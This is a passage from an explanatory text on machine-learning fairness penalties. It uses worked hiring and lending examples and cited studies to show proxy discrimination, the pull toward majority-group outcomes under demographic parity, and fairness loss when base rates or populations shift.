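A penalty can also help a group on average while harming some of its members. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, examine models that use the sensitive attribute in training but not when making decisions. Such a model can narrow a gap by relying on other traits correlated with group membership. In their hiring example, the employer wants experienced workers, men have more experience on average, and women tend to have longer hair. A model that is not given applicants' sex when making decisions can hire more women by rewarding long hair, which is irrelevant to the job and puts women with short hair at a disadvantage.

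Suppose there are 100 male and 100 female applicants. Sixty of the men and 40 of the women have enough experience, and 20% of the men and 80% of the women have long hair, whatever their experience. An unpenalised model hires the 100 experienced applicants. To hire equal numbers of men and women without seeing sex, a penalised model rejects a quarter of the experienced applicants with short hair and hires a quarter of the inexperienced applicants with long hair.

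| People hired | No penalty | Penalty, sex not an input | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced men | 60 | 48 | 50 |
| Inexperienced men | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Experienced women | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| Inexperienced women | 0 | 12 | 10 |

The penalised model and separate thresholds both hire 50 men and 50 women. But the penalised model rejects two experienced women because they have short hair and hires two inexperienced men because they have long hair. It changes 28 decisions, while separate thresholds change only 20 and hire the most experienced applicants of each sex. Lipton and colleagues therefore prefer explicit group thresholds when the aim is to reduce a disparity. Such thresholds are more accurate for the same gap, and the employer can see exactly what preference it is giving.

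One objection to separate thresholds is that an employer may be legally barred from using them, and many developers do not know the attribute when deciding. Lipton and colleagues can answer that rewarding long hair still treats people differently by sex, only less accurately. A developer who has to use a penalty can reduce the harm by removing features that have no legitimate connection to the decision. The developer can also list the people whose outcomes changed and check whether the model rejected well-qualified members of the group it was meant to help.

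All three kinds of penalty can cause this problem because they all work through the same inputs, but they may change different decisions. Suppose a linear model gives one point for experience and a third of a point for long hair. Men and women then have the same average score, 0.67, so the correlation between score and gender is zero. At a threshold of 0.5, the model still hires 60 men and 40 women. The correlation penalty has made the model reward hair length without changing who gets a job, whereas a penalty on the hiring rates would still be positive. None of the earlier comparisons followed individual decisions, so how much the three kinds differ on real data is untested.

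Choosing whom to compare matters more in this example. If experience is the true label, the original model has no errors, and a penalty that compares only people with the same label does not change it. With a less accurate model, even that penalty could lead the model to reward irrelevant traits.

### The pull toward the majority

When groups differ in size, a penalty for demographic parity tends to move the smaller group's outcomes toward the larger group's. Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024) analyse this effect in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms* and find that training on unbalanced data can bias predictions toward the majority group's pattern.

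The cause is that the main loss counts people, not groups. Suppose a bank has 1,800 majority borrowers, of whom 30% will default, and 200 minority borrowers, of whom 10% will default. A perfect predictor refuses 540 people in the majority and 20 in the minority. Full parity requires one refusal rate for both groups:

| Refusal rate for both groups | Mistakes in majority | Mistakes in minority | Total |
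|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 360 | 0 | 360 |
| 20% | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| 30% | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The bank loses least by applying the majority's approval rate to everyone. It then refuses 40 minority borrowers who would have repaid and changes no decision in the majority. If the default rates were the other way round, the bank would make 40 loans to minority borrowers who could not repay them, and the majority's decisions would again stay the same.

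A correlation penalty has a similar but slightly weaker effect. If the main loss is squared error and the model can shift each group's scores freely, the best common average is the average over all borrowers, which is 0.28 here. The majority's average score falls by 0.02, and the minority's rises by 0.18. Exact distribution matching gives the same averages under these assumptions. Both methods therefore move the minority 90% of the way to the majority's rate, while a penalty on decisions can move it all the way. This comparison follows from the arithmetic, and experiments with real models could rank the penalties differently.

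Lei and colleagues propose a robust form of training that minimises the loss under the least favourable group proportions within some distance of the observed ones. This prevents the model from neglecting a group merely because it is small. In the bank's example, if the range of proportions includes minority shares up to 60%, the best common refusal rate is 20%. If it includes shares only up to 40%, the best rate remains 30%, so a narrow range may have no effect.

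The robust solution makes 200 mistakes on the actual borrowers instead of 40. Most affect majority borrowers, but 20 minority borrowers still lose loans they would have repaid. The bank should consider whether it wants full parity before accepting 160 more mistakes to distribute them differently.

### When the link between label and group changes

A model can meet a fairness target in testing but miss it later because the groups' base rates have changed. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023) show in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* that a stronger correlation between the true label and the sensitive attribute worsens the best possible trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity, if the overall share of positive labels and the group sizes stay the same. If the correlation weakens after training, the model may keep giving up accuracy that it no longer needs to.

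A model that achieves parity can also become unfair again if default rates change. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 borrowers, 10% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 defaulted, and the bank achieved parity by refusing 200 people from each. In group 0, it refused every defaulter and a ninth of the reliable borrowers, but in group 1 it refused only two-thirds of the defaulters. Suppose the default rate later becomes 20% in both groups, and the model still refuses the same share of defaulters and of reliable borrowers within each group. It now refuses 289 people from group 0 and 133 from group 1, whereas the original perfect predictor would have refused 200 from each.

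By contrast, each group's false positive and false negative rates stay the same if only the proportions of reliable borrowers and defaulters change and the people within each category remain similar. If a model's error rates were equal across groups before the change, they remain equal after it. For this risk, whether a penalty compares everyone or only people with the same true label therefore matters more than whether it is a correlation, distribution-matching or error-rate penalty.

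Roh and colleagues tested demographic parity on data in which the difference between the groups' base rates was half as large as in training. In their remedy, the developer estimates the new difference from a small labelled sample, resamples the training data to match it while changing the original proportions as little as possible, and trains with any fairness method. The table shows the largest difference between a group's rate of positive decisions and the overall rate, averaged over five runs.

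| Training method | Artificial data | After resampling | COMPAS | After resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance method of Zafar and colleagues | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| Adversarial training | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.054 | 0.045 |
| FairBatch (adjusts each group's share of the batch) | 0.048 | 0.003 | 0.038 | 0.027 |

Ordinary logistic regression had differences of 0.173 on the artificial data and 0.129 on COMPAS, so the fairness methods still helped after the change. Resampling reduced the difference further in every case, but for the covariance method the improvement was smaller than the standard deviation between runs on both datasets. The results do not include the unchanged test data, so they do not show how much fairness each method lost. The experiment did not include a distribution-matching penalty.

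The small labelled sample seems practical to collect. Roh and colleagues trained on census data from the 1990s and tested on data from the 2010s. Using 1,000 new records, they estimated the difference in base rates as 0.140, close to the true value of 0.147.

Real populations can change in other ways too, and then equal error rates may not last either. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Your Fairness?*, trained models on the Adult data, collected before 1996, and tested them on census data from 2015. They added together the gaps in false positive and false negative rates between men and women:

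| Training method | Original test data | 2015 data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.5 points | 14.7 points |
| LAFTR (adversary on the hidden representation) | 12.0 points | 14.8 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 5.9 points | 12.4 points |
| Their own method | 4.8 points | 8.2 points |

The two existing adversarial methods lost most or all of their advantage over ordinary training. The method that Wang and colleagues propose kept more of its advantage. It also tries to make the model equally sensitive to changes in the data for both groups, by using MMD to match the curvature of the loss around each group's examples. The experiment did not test MMD on scores, a correlation penalty or an error-rate penalty, so it does not show which of these three would keep its advantage longest under this kind of change.
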